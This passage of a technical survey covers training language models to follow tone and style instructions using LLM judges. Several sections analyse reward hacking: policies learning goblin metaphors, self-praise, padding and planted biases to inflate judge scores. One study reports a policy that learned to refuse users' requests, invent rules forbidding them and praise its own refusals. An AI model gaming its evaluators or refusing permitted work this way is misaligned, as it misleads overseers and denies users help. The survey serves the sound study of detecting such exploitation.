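The first factor on the right is the chance that the response meets the constraint, and the second is how natural the response is as an answer to the request without the constraint. A rule-based reward includes only the first factor, which the checker measures.

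To repair this, a test with Qwen3-1.7B added a bonus for responses that were likely under the original model. The policy exploited the bonus by writing long, repetitive text, which is very predictable, and quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

Their method, CALIF, therefore rewards a range of likelihoods instead of the highest. Before training, the original model writes one response to the full prompt and one to the request without the constraint. The average log-likelihood per token of each response, given the request alone, sets the lower limit ℓ₀ and the upper limit ℓ₁. If v is the share of constraints that a new response meets and ℓ is its own log-likelihood, the reward is normally

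- v, if ℓ is below ℓ₀
- v + 0.1, if ℓ is between the limits and v is above zero
- 0, if ℓ is above ℓ₁

A response of just "config" would probably fall below the lower limit and miss the bonus, while endless repetition would exceed the upper limit and earn nothing. With CALIF, the five models met the constraints of 34.6% of IFBench prompts on average and kept a quality score of 4.59. CALIF avoided the loss of quality seen with ordinary rule-based training, but produced less than half of its gain in meeting constraints. Across three benchmarks with broader criteria, models trained with CALIF beat the untrained models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while models given ordinary rule-based training did so in 14.

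CALIF uses no judge during training, which removes one source of error. Instead, it uses likelihood as a stand-in for quality. But a cold, conventional apology may be just as likely as a warm one, so CALIF has no obvious way to improve tone.

### Precision against variety

Zeng and colleagues changed the precision of the reward and the type of constraint at the same time, so their experiment can't show which mattered more. Hard-only and mixed training performed about equally well in it. Their remedy, HPPT, keeps up to one soft constraint in each instruction, which would make little sense if soft constraints only added noise.

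*TinyJudge* reports IFEval scores after mixed training of 79.0 with Qwen2.5-32B as the judge, 78.4 with Qwen3-32B and 76.8 with QwQ-32B. This is the reverse of the judges' order in the precision test, although the paper concludes that stronger judges lead to better models. The differences are small enough to be chance, but they don't support a close link between measured precision and training results.

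The researchers also trained on one category of soft constraint at a time. Training on style alone gave a CFBench score of 50, compared with 47 for all soft constraints together and 49 for hard constraints alone. The judge may have been more reliable because it had fewer constraints to check at once. Even with an imperfect judge of style, the model did as well as one trained on exact rewards.

Dash and colleagues showed with hard constraints that precision matters when everything else is equal. Variety also helps, at least when the rewards are exact. It is still unknown how much precision a developer should give up to include tone, because none of these studies had people rate the tone of the trained models' responses. Researchers could test this by training the same model on the same tone instructions twice, once with a lenient judge and once with a stricter one, and then asking people which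 version writes warmer letters.

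## How trained models exploit a judge of style

ChatGPT users could once choose a personality called "Nerdy", and OpenAI trained its models with a reward for writing in that style. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the reward also taught the models to mention goblins.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

The Nerdy personality's instruction was to be playful and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". A metaphor about goblins or gremlins is one way to do that. OpenAI compared training outputs for the same task and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the Nerdy reward tended to score outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than those with neither word.

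Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common in Nerdy responses as in the rest.

Even a slight preference can have this effect. OpenAI doesn't name its training algorithm, but this can happen with GRPO. Suppose a judge scores eight playful answers for style, giving 0.82 to the two that mention goblins and 0.80 to the other six. Because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, the goblin answers get an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58, the same as if they had scored 1 and 0.

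During training, the habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy prompt, where creature words became more common by nearly the same proportion as with it. OpenAI attributes this to reinforcement learning, which doesn't reliably confine a habit to the setting where it was rewarded, and to developers reusing a model's outputs as examples for later models to imitate. Among the examples for GPT-5.5, OpenAI found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

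OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. That model never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed its coding agent, Codex, never to talk about "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals" unless they were clearly relevant (The Decoder, *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*).

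OpenAI doesn't explain how it built the reward, whose scores may have come from an LLM judge with written criteria, a preference reward model or something else. It doesn't report how much higher the creature outputs scored or how many datasets it audited. It also doesn't describe training a model without the reward to see whether the goblins would disappear, so the evidence that the reward caused them consists of several consistent patterns.

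The same goblin metaphor kept appearing, and a judge that reads one response at a time can't detect that thousands of others use it too. The reward may still have scored each response correctly, since a goblin metaphor may be a good answer to a request for playful prose.

### Which biases a policy finds

A real judge has many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore deliberately added biases to the reward. One judge scored each response from 0 to 1 in the normal way, and a second checked it for a chosen feature. Any response with the feature earned a bonus of 0.5, regardless of its quality.

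Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on two sets of prompts, the VerInstruct instructions from VerIF and the medical questions of HealthBench. In each run, the second judge favoured certain words, polite or reassuring closing phrases, a three-part layout, or self-praise. Testing these four biases on both prompt sets took eight runs, and the model exploited the bias in six. They counted exploitation as starting once the bonus had clearly raised the average reward and the favoured feature was common among the top-scoring responses.

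| Prompts | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Exploitation starts at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Polite or reassuring closings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Three-part layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio is calculated over the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. It is the odds that a successful response has the feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. If good apology letters end with warm wishes as often as poor ones, the ratio is 1. Wang and colleagues conclude that a policy finds a bias sooner when the feature tends to accompany successful responses, because ordinary training then reinforces both.

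The six runs fit that account fairly well, but a further test in the same paper does not. Wang and colleagues repeated two of the runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 and report that the pattern held. At both sizes, however, the layout run on the instructions had a higher odds ratio than the run on medical questions with favoured words, but exploitation began much later (at step 316 rather than 133 with the smaller bonus, and 262 rather than 70 with the larger). The two runs used different prompts, which may explain the reversal, but the odds ratio is evidently not the only thing that affects when exploitation begins.

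Exploitation probably also depends on how often the policy produces the feature to begin with. Wang and colleagues suggest that two runs showed no exploitation because the features were rare. One run tested polite closings on the instructions, and the other tested the three-part layout on medical questions.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this idea directly. They trained a small model on mathematics problems with LLM judges that sometimes accept answers with no real content. For each type of empty answer, they calculated its "exposure" before training:

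exposure = responses per step × share of responses of that type × judge's false approval rate for it

Suppose a policy writes 256 letters per step and uses one stock phrase in 2% of them. If the judge wrongly approves 60% of the letters with that phrase, the exposure is about 3.1 wrongly approved letters per step (256 × 0.02 × 0.6). Another phrase appears in only 0.5% of letters, but the judge wrongly approves all of them, for an exposure of about 1.3. The policy should exploit the first phrase first, even though the judge has a higher error rate on the second.

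The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The type it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false approval rate in only 6. In some runs, a type that the judge accepted even more often took over later. The model almost never produced the empty answers on its own, so Lyu and colleagues had to add them to its earlier training examples. Without that addition, they saw no exploitation in 300 training steps.

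They also saw none on easy problems, where many honest answers earn the reward too. A response has an advantage of +2.65 if it is the only one of eight approved, but only +0.38 if it is one of seven approved. A trick therefore earns little extra reward from a yes-or-no judge that passes most letters for tone. It can still earn a large advantage from a judge that gives finer scores, as the goblin example with 0.80 and 0.82 shows.

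### Judge errors and missing criteria

A policy can exploit gaps in the rubric as well as the judge's errors. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish two failures. In the first, the judge credits a criterion that the response doesn't meet. In the second, the judge applies the rubric correctly, but the rubric omits something that matters.

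A rubric for an apology letter might ask for an apology, an acknowledgement of the customer's trouble and a friendly close. A lenient judge might credit an acknowledgement that isn't there. But even a perfect judge would give full marks to a letter that meets all three criteria and apologises six times in four paragraphs, because the rubric doesn't forbid repetition.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). They checked the training judge against a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

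| Training judge | Agreement with panel, medical and science | New credits rejected, medical | New credits rejected, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% and 75.8% | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% and 92.1% | 15% to 21% | 19% to 28% |

These percentages overstate the overall error rate. A criterion that the judge rejects at one check and passes by mistake at the next counts as a new credit, so mistakes are more common among new credits than among all credits. The share of mistakes can also rise just because the policy has stopped making real progress, which leaves mostly mistakes among the new credits.

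The reward curves are therefore stronger evidence of exploitation. With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising in both subjects, while the reward calculated from the panel's verdicts levelled off. On the medical questions, the panel-based reward rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then fell to 0.360 by step 450. With the strong judge, the two rewards stayed close together. The weak judge's problem persisted with larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

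Results on HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1, were similar. The score of the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of the gain, though the paper reports a quarter. The policy trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316.

The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes, but the strong one made about a seventh as many. The most common mistake, at 32.9% of cases, was to credit a criterion with two required parts, such as "professional and warm", when the response met only one.

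The strong judge did not prevent the second failure. The panel compared medical answers from before and after training with this judge. With the rubric in hand, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the untrained one on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, suggest why:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
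|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

After training, the policy's answers were nearly three times as long. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% rewarded it for avoiding errors or other faults. The policy learned to add material. Criteria on style and communication carried 11.3% of the weight. The share of these criteria that responses met rose by only 5.7 points, compared with 34.9 points for safety disclaimers, presumably because adding a disclaimer is easier than writing clearly.

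The comparison without a rubric was not fully neutral. Its prompt called for separate scores on conciseness and relevance, and for a lower score when a response lists many items and gets several wrong than when it is shorter and accurate. Those are sensible standards for medical advice, but they penalise what training had encouraged, and a judge with different instructions might have found a smaller loss. On HealthBench's questions, the overall rating fell by 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 here.

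### Training with one judge, evaluating with another

Using a stronger model to check a weaker one goes back to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). They wanted to measure what happens when a policy is optimised too hard for an imperfect reward, but this required far more human ratings than they could afford. They therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of responses, then optimised policies for the smaller models' scores and tracked the gold score.

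The gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score went on rising. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with

R = d × (α − β log d)

Here d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point (the square root of the KL divergence), and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gold score peaks where log d = α/β − 1, and training past that point lowers it. Policies trained against larger reward models reached higher gold scores. Adding a KL penalty did not measurably change the gold score at a given distance, and acted much like stopping training early.

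*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still uses this design, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as its gold standard. The design makes experiments cheap and repeatable, and the gold model's scores are correct by definition. For the same reason, the experiment can't detect a policy that has learned to exploit the gold model too.

That happened in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). They tested whether training works better with judges that reason at length before scoring. The gold judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored responses from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. They then trained policies with these judges for up to 1,200 steps. Agreement in the table is Krippendorff's alpha times 100.

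| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' final gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, never shown the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | High |

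Agreement on a fixed set of responses predicted training results poorly. The judge with the highest agreement produced policies that the gold judge eventually rated badly, while one of the two judges with the lowest agreement produced policies that the gold judge rated highly. Training with any judge without reasoning ended in exploitation, and using a larger one only delayed it.

In the successful runs, however, gold scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. Liu and colleagues read the outputs of one such policy, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it had learned to refuse users' requests, invent rules that forbade them and add notes praising the refusals. The gold judge gave these outputs high scores, and warning it about this trick in its prompt didn't help.

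The trick also worked on a judge not used in training. In the Arena-Hard benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with a baseline's. The policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. A second policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of responses, reached 90.8% by a related method.

Liu and colleagues describe reasoning judges as more effective by the gold judge's standard, which is true but of little use to a developer. The small judges may have learned the gold judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so that a policy that fooled them also fooled the gold judge. Policies trained with judges that never saw this reasoning did not fool the gold judge. But this can't fully explain the result, because the same strategy also fooled GPT-4.1.

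The result also casts some doubt on the strong judge used by Mahmoud and colleagues, the same GPT-OSS-120B. It held up well in their runs, but these lasted under 500 steps. Steps in the two studies aren't directly comparable, so it is hard to know whether a model trained for longer would have learned to exploit it.

### Telling exploitation from improvement

If the evaluator is also a language model, a rising score can mean that the policy writes better or that it exploits a weakness the evaluator shares with the training judge. A falling score is easier to interpret because it shows at least that the two judges no longer agree. In the experiments by Zeng and colleagues, test scores fell behind the reward, but this was weaker evidence because the curves came from different constraints.

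A panel from several model families reduces the risk of a shared weakness. Mahmoud and colleagues counted a credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it, which makes false alarms rarer but misses any trick that fools even one member.

A benchmark graded by programs avoids the problem altogether, though it can't measure tone. Wang and colleagues tested their trained models on IFBench, which uses rule checkers, as well as on Arena-Hard:

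| Training on VerInstruct | IFBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| No planted bias | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Bias for certain words | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| Bias for a three-part layout | 27.3 | 7.0 |
| Bias for self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 |

The model that had learned to praise itself scored worst of the five at following instructions when programs did the checking, but the LLM judge on Arena-Hard ranked it best. The Arena-Hard differences are small, but anyone who relied on that benchmark alone would have seen no sign of the problem.

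Another approach is to search the training record for habits that spread. Wang and colleagues built an LLM agent that does this by reading responses and rewards from different steps, then narrowing down when the habit started, without access to the unbiased scores. The better of two versions found exploitation in all six runs and misdated its start by 20 steps on average, mostly because of one run in which the habit emerged gradually. Simpler monitors that looked at each step separately missed three of the six. But the main evaluation included only runs with exploitation, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

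Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no second judge. They show the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking at about the point where the panel's scores peaked, while the training reward showed no sign of a problem. A developer could use this measure to decide when to stop training, but it can't detect a criterion missing from the rubric, because it uses the rubric as the definition of a good answer.

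Human checks were limited in all of these studies:

| Study | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Experts marked about 6,400 criteria as met or not, on answers by GPT-4 models | F1 of 79.4 to 81.3 for panel members, 80.1 and 80.2 for the strong judge, 74.5 and 76.3 for the weak one |
| Wang and colleagues | Two of the researchers scored responses from 24 training steps | Average difference of 0.095 from the unbiased judge, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
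| Wang and colleagues | Five of the researchers looked for the planted habit in 120 responses | Krippendorff's alpha of 0.90 |
| Liu and colleagues | The researchers read 100 outputs of one policy | The same deception throughout |
| Lyu and colleagues | Blind check of 200 mathematics answers | 195 matched the checking program |

The experts in the first row agreed with GPT-OSS-120B as much as with the panel members, so when the panel rejected 15% to 28% of that judge's new credits, the panel may sometimes have been wrong. The experts also read answers that other models wrote before any of this training, so their labels don't show how well the panel grades answers from a policy trained for hundreds of steps to score well with a judge.

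In the second row, two people did score the trained policy's responses, but they had designed the experiment and used the same guidelines as the judge. In the third, agreement was high because the raters were looking for a known habit. None of the studies had independent readers compare a policy's writing before and after training, and none tested whether a policy had followed an instruction about tone. OpenAI learned of the goblins because users and employees, who had no rubric, noticed that the same words kept turning up and complained.

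Reading 100 outputs was enough to expose the deception that GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 both missed, though that exploit was crude. Someone reading 100 apology letters would notice one that refuses to apologise, but might not notice that the letters had become slightly more gushing since the start of training without early ones to compare them with.

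## Ways to make the reward more precise

A developer who wants to reward tone can try to make each of the judge's verdicts more accurate, choose training prompts on which the judge errs less, or make its errors harder to exploit. Researchers have tried all three, but they checked only some of the results against human labels, and none had people rate the tone of a trained model's writing.

### More computation per verdict

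The simplest remedy is to keep the same judge and use more compute on each verdict. One way is to ask about one constraint per call, which helped all four judges that Zeng and colleagues tested. In *Instructions are all you need*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model twice with QwQ-32B as the judge, once with a verdict on each constraint and once with a verdict on the whole instruction. The model trained with per-constraint verdicts scored 51.1 on FollowBench, compared with 45.8 for the other, and also led by 2.6 points on IFEval and 1 point on CFBench. In a separate speed test, judging each constraint took only about 4% longer, presumably because the calls ran in parallel. The slowdown would be larger for a developer with fewer processors.

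Wen and colleagues tested two other options, reasoning and voting, against their human labels. The table gives each judge's rank correlation with the human ordering of responses. The fresh human team scored 0.755 on this measure.

| Setting | GLM-4.6 | Qwen-3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, one verdict | 0.284 | 0.253 |
| Reasoning, one verdict | 0.422 | 0.285 |
| Reasoning, majority of three | 0.460 | 0.298 |
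| Reasoning, majority of five | 0.484 | 0.296 |
| Reasoning, majority of nine | 0.480 | 0.294 |

GLM-4.6 orders about 71% of pairs correctly with reasoning and 64% without, excluding ties. Voting then adds another 3 points, and the gain levels off after five votes. Qwen-3-32B stays between 63% and 65% in every setting, probably because it repeats most of its mistakes from one run to the next.

With a single verdict each, GPT-5-mini reached 0.519 and Gemini-3-Flash 0.572, so switching to a better judge helped more than asking GLM-4.6 five times. Extra votes also slow training. Computing the rewards already took about 80% of each step in VerIF, so if five votes took five times as long as one, a step would last about four times as long.

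These correlations cover every kind of constraint. Style was among the hardest categories for judges, and no separate results show whether reasoning or voting helps there.

### Small specialist judges

TinyJudge, which Zeng and colleagues propose in their second paper, instead reduces the compute needed for judging. It replaces one large judge with three very small ones, for style, semantics and structure. Style means tone, atmosphere or persona. Semantics covers required or forbidden content and devices such as metaphor, and structure covers the logical arrangement of a text. Zeng and colleagues sorted soft constraints into seven categories and chose these three because training on each alone gave CFBench scores of 49 or 50, compared with 45 to 47 for the other four.

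To build a judge, they have Gemini-3.0-Pro add a soft constraint of the right kind to an existing request. Three models of different strengths write responses, so that the examples include common failures. Gemini-3.0-Pro then marks each response as complying or not, and a model with 0.6 billion parameters learns to reproduce the marks. In GRPO training, rule checkers grade the hard constraints and each small judge grades its own kind of soft constraint. The reward is

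R = average of the rule verdicts + average of the small judges' verdicts

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, with Qwen3-32B judging the same three kinds of constraint for comparison.

| Benchmark | Constraints | Before training | Qwen3-32B as judge | TinyJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Hard | 72.5 | 79.5 | 82.8 |
| Multi-IF | Hard | 51.1 | 57.1 | 64.9 |
| IFBench | Hard | 28.9 | 31.0 | 35.0 |
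| CFBench | Both | 44.0 | 49.0 | 54.0 |
| FollowBench | Both | 61.4 | 69.7 | 70.9 |
| Average | | 51.56 | 57.25 | 61.52 |

The gain of about 10% in the abstract is relative to the untrained model. The gain over the large judge is 4.3 points, and 4.0 points for a 32-billion-parameter policy.

TinyJudge's biggest lead is on Multi-IF, which has only hard constraints, and the small judges never grade those. Perhaps less noise in the soft verdicts gives the exact verdicts more influence on the update. The two runs may also have combined their verdicts differently, since the paper doesn't state whether the large judge's run used the same formula. Either way, the result is weak evidence that the small judges recognise tone better.

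The time saving is clearer. A hundred training steps took 8.1 hours with the small judges, 23.4 hours with Qwen3-32B and 6.9 hours with rule checkers alone. But the small judges are less flexible, since each new kind of constraint needs its own labelled data and judge.

An ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, showed that narrowing the range of constraints helped more than splitting the work among judges. With 4-billion-parameter judges, the average of IFEval and CFBench was 63.9 when one judge handled all soft constraints, 66.8 when one judge handled only the three chosen kinds, and 68.8 when three specialists split those kinds among them.

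Nobody has checked the small judges against human labels, and their reported agreement with Gemini-3.0-Pro is a poor guide to training results. The 4-billion-parameter judges agreed with Gemini more often than the 0.6-billion-parameter ones, yet policies trained with the two sizes scored within half a point of each other. Zeng and colleagues had human labels for 100 soft-constraint instances but report no results for the small judges on them.

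The teacher's accuracy also limits the student's, as the paper acknowledges. By the earlier estimate from IF-RewardBench, a perfect copy of Gemini-3-Pro would miss about 40% of violations, though that would still be a large improvement on Qwen-3-32B.

### Choosing the training prompts

In *Precision over Diversity*, Zeng and colleagues kept Qwen3-32B as the judge and changed the training data. In their method, HPPT, they first train the policy on all the prompts for a pilot period, such as five epochs (passes through the data), and discard every prompt that never earned a reward. They then limit each remaining prompt to at most one soft constraint.

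For Qwen2.5-7B, the ablation reports an average score of 51.56 before training, 62.73 with filtering alone and 64.79 with both steps. Filtering seems to account for 11.2 of the 13.2 points, but this includes what ordinary training would have achieved anyway. Adding the result for ordinary mixed training separates the two:

| Training data | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 51.56 | – |
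| Mixed constraints, all prompts | 57.26 | +5.70 |
| The same, filtered | 62.73 | +5.47 |
| Filtered, with at most one soft constraint | 64.79 | +2.06 |

Filtering removes prompts whose responses all earn zero. The policy learns nothing from these prompts, so removing them makes a larger share of each batch useful. Filtering provides nearly three quarters of HPPT's advantage over ordinary mixed training, but it does not correct a judge that is too lenient about tone.

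The filter also relies on the judge's verdicts. Suppose all of a prompt's responses meet its hard constraints but violate all five of its soft ones. With the error rates assumed earlier, Qwen3-32B would wrongly pass each response about 31% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would have a 5% chance of rejecting all eight responses in one epoch and less than a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in all five epochs, so the filter would almost always keep the prompt. The filter probably removes mainly prompts whose hard constraints the policy can't meet, because the rule checker is much stricter than the judge.

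The second step does address judge error, because with only one soft constraint in the prompt, every judge call is effectively pointwise. This step added 2 to 3 points on four of the benchmarks but only 0.05 on FollowBench. Zeng and colleagues didn't test it without the filter, so its effect alone could be larger or smaller. Its drawback is that the policy is never trained to meet several soft constraints at once, although users often ask for that.

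HPPT cut the time per training step from 19.6 minutes to 8.2 for the 32-billion-parameter model, but this 58% reduction, cited in the abstract, excludes the pilot. At the listed batch size of 128, the pilot's five passes through 22,000 prompts would take about 860 steps, more than the 600 in the main run. With the pilot included, HPPT could take longer than ordinary mixed training unless the developer reuses the filtered data or runs a shorter pilot.

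HPPT's average of 64.79 is also higher than TinyJudge's 61.52 for the same starting model, although *TinyJudge* doesn't make the comparison. Better-chosen prompts with an ordinary judge apparently raised scores on these benchmarks more than specialist judges did. But three of the five benchmarks contain only hard constraints, and no people rated either model's responses.

### Hiding part of the rubric

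A developer can also leave the judge's errors in place and make them harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) computes the reward from a random subset of the rubric's criteria, which changes at each training step. All the responses to a prompt share the same subset, so GRPO can still compare them. The judge still grades every criterion in one call, so the method adds almost no computation.

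The idea is that a trick which satisfies one criterion should no longer pay off every time. Suppose an apology rubric has ten equally weighted criteria. Letter A contains a stock phrase that satisfies one criterion most of its group fails, which puts it 0.8 above the group's average there. Letter B is 0.2 above average on each of four criteria. Both are average on everything else, so each leads by 0.8 in total. If each criterion has a chance f of being left out, then

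average lead = (1 − f) × full lead

variance of the lead = f(1 − f) × sum of the squared leads on each criterion

With f at 50%, both letters lead by 0.4 on average. Letter A's lead has a standard deviation of 0.4, because it is either 0.8 or zero, while letter B's has a standard deviation of 0.2. The phrase therefore earns a less steady reward than broad improvement does. It still raises the reward on average, so this argument suggests that dropout slows exploitation but doesn't prevent it. Yang and colleagues present the argument as an intuition, not a proven explanation.

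They trained models on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, grade responses to questions from separate benchmarks. The table gives the 8-billion-parameter model's peak scores from Claude and its average scores over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | Medical, peak | Medical, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
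|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout helped late in training, by up to 7 points here and by up to 3 on the medical questions with a smaller model, but scores still fell far below their peak. Stopping ordinary training on the science questions near step 200 would have produced a better model than training with dropout to step 600, so dropout is most useful to a developer who can't tell when to stop. Dropping about 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none.

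Rubrics often contain overlapping criteria, which makes dropout less effective. If two criteria both require a friendly close, dropping each with a 50% chance removes both only a quarter of the time. Block dropout removes similar criteria together, so the requirement disappears half of the time. It did better than ordinary dropout on both subjects at every model size.

Dropping criteria helped less with tone. At the end of training, Claude judged that the model met 35.4% of communication criteria without dropout and 35.9% with half the criteria dropped, while the share of clinical criteria met rose from 50.2% to 54.1%. A prompt with a tone instruction may also have too few criteria for dropout to apply. The method always keeps at least three, so it would not affect a prompt that asks only for an apology letter under 120 words in a warm, professional tone.

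Claude was the only judge of quality, with no human ratings, and the scores come from one run per setting. Training without dropout did have a visible problem, though. Late in training, every response to the science questions ran to the length limit, and much of the text was repeated headings and placeholder lists.

### Fitting the judge to human raters

If a judge differs from people mainly in where it sets the pass mark, training it on human ratings could correct the mark. Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) did this in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* with soft prompt tuning, which leaves the model itself unchanged. A language model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers before processing it. The researchers put 32 extra lists in front of the judge's prompt and adjusted only those numbers until the judge's scores matched people's.

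The ratings cover replies from conversations between customers and shopping chatbots. Three people scored each reply from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation, but not for warmth. Toxicity is the closest of the three to a tone instruction, because its top score requires a "polite, factual, and professional tone". The training set had 9,615 replies and the test set had another 1,941.

Tuning brought four open models closer to the human ratings on all three qualities. Tuned Qwen 3.5 9B agreed with people better than untuned GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra did. Before tuning, Llama 3.1 8B had a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.54 on toxicity, which means it disagreed with people more than expected by chance. It had apparently applied the scale in reverse, since reversing its scores raised alpha to 0.39.

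Adding the human annotators' guidelines to the prompt fixed much of this without any training. With them, Llama's alpha for toxicity rose to 0.64, and tuning raised it to about 0.75. For Qwen 3.5 9B, the guidelines alone raised alpha from −0.40 to 0.76. The guidelines had mixed effects on bias and personalisation, but trying them takes almost no work, so a developer should do so before collecting thousands of ratings.

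These results support the idea that some disagreement comes from how a judge uses the scale, but they don't show that tuning helps a judge detect coldness it had missed. Janusko and colleagues leave open whether the learned prompt adds knowledge or only makes better use of the model's existing knowledge. Each learned prompt is specific to one judge model and one quality, so a new judge would need a new prompt. The researchers didn't use the tuned judges as training rewards, and training a policy on those rewards might expose errors that don't show up on a fixed test set.

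Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models*, improved agreement with people without fitting a judge to their ratings. They gave counting and format checks to programs and had a different LLM from the one that wrote the response judge the rest. Three experts labelled 1,000 constraints for comparison. These are the results for constraints that depend on meaning:

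| Judge | Accuracy | Cohen's kappa | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model that wrote the response | 85.6% | 0.72 | 8.9% |
| A single separate LLM | 86.4% | 0.74 | 8.2% |
| The separated pipeline | 92.1% | 0.85 | 3.4% |

A single separate LLM reached only 0.74, so removing a model's preference for its own writing explains little of the rise to 0.85, although Zhao and colleagues credit it for the gain. Removing length and format checks from the judge's prompt may have helped more, because criteria in the same prompt can interfere with one another.

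The reported kappa is slightly puzzling, because yes-or-no verdicts with 92.1% accuracy allow a kappa of at most 0.84. The labels may have had more than two levels. If the false positive rate has its usual meaning, the pipeline caught 96.6% of violations, far more than any judge caught in IF-RewardBench, which suggests that these items were much easier. Most of the training runs described earlier already used programs for hard constraints and a separate model as judge, so this remedy may add little to them.

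### Labels from the instructions themselves

Human ratings are expensive, so Ren and colleagues get their labels from the way they build the instructions. They add constraints to a request one at a time and have a model respond at each stage. For example, the first version might ask for an apology under 120 words, and the second might also ask for a warm tone. The response to the second version is then labeled as warm and the response to the first as not warm. A 7-billion-parameter classifier trained on such pairs estimates the probability that a response meets a constraint, and that probability is the reward.

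The labels record whether someone asked for warmth, not whether the letter is warm. A model may write a warm letter without being asked, or fail to write one when asked. To test the labels, three students ranked the responses in 50 groups of five, where each response came from a version of the prompt with one more constraint than the last. Their ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.94 with the expected order. A classifier trained on hand-labelled data was no more accurate than the original, so mistakes in the automatic labels seem to have done little harm.

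Ranking whole responses is an easier test than checking each label, though, because a mistake about one constraint may not change the order. These responses, like the bad examples Hong and colleagues generated, also include few letters that try to be warm and fall short.

Ren and colleagues compared their classifier with QwQ-32B on separate human rankings, using instructions with five constraints. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each:

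| Reward model | Correlation with people | Time | IFEval | CFBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | – | 61.7 | 36.0 | 41.7 |
| QwQ-32B, each constraint | 0.748 | 37.1 seconds | 72.5 | 46.0 | 51.1 |
| Their classifier | 0.612 | 0.3 seconds | 71.7 | 42.0 | 49.1 |

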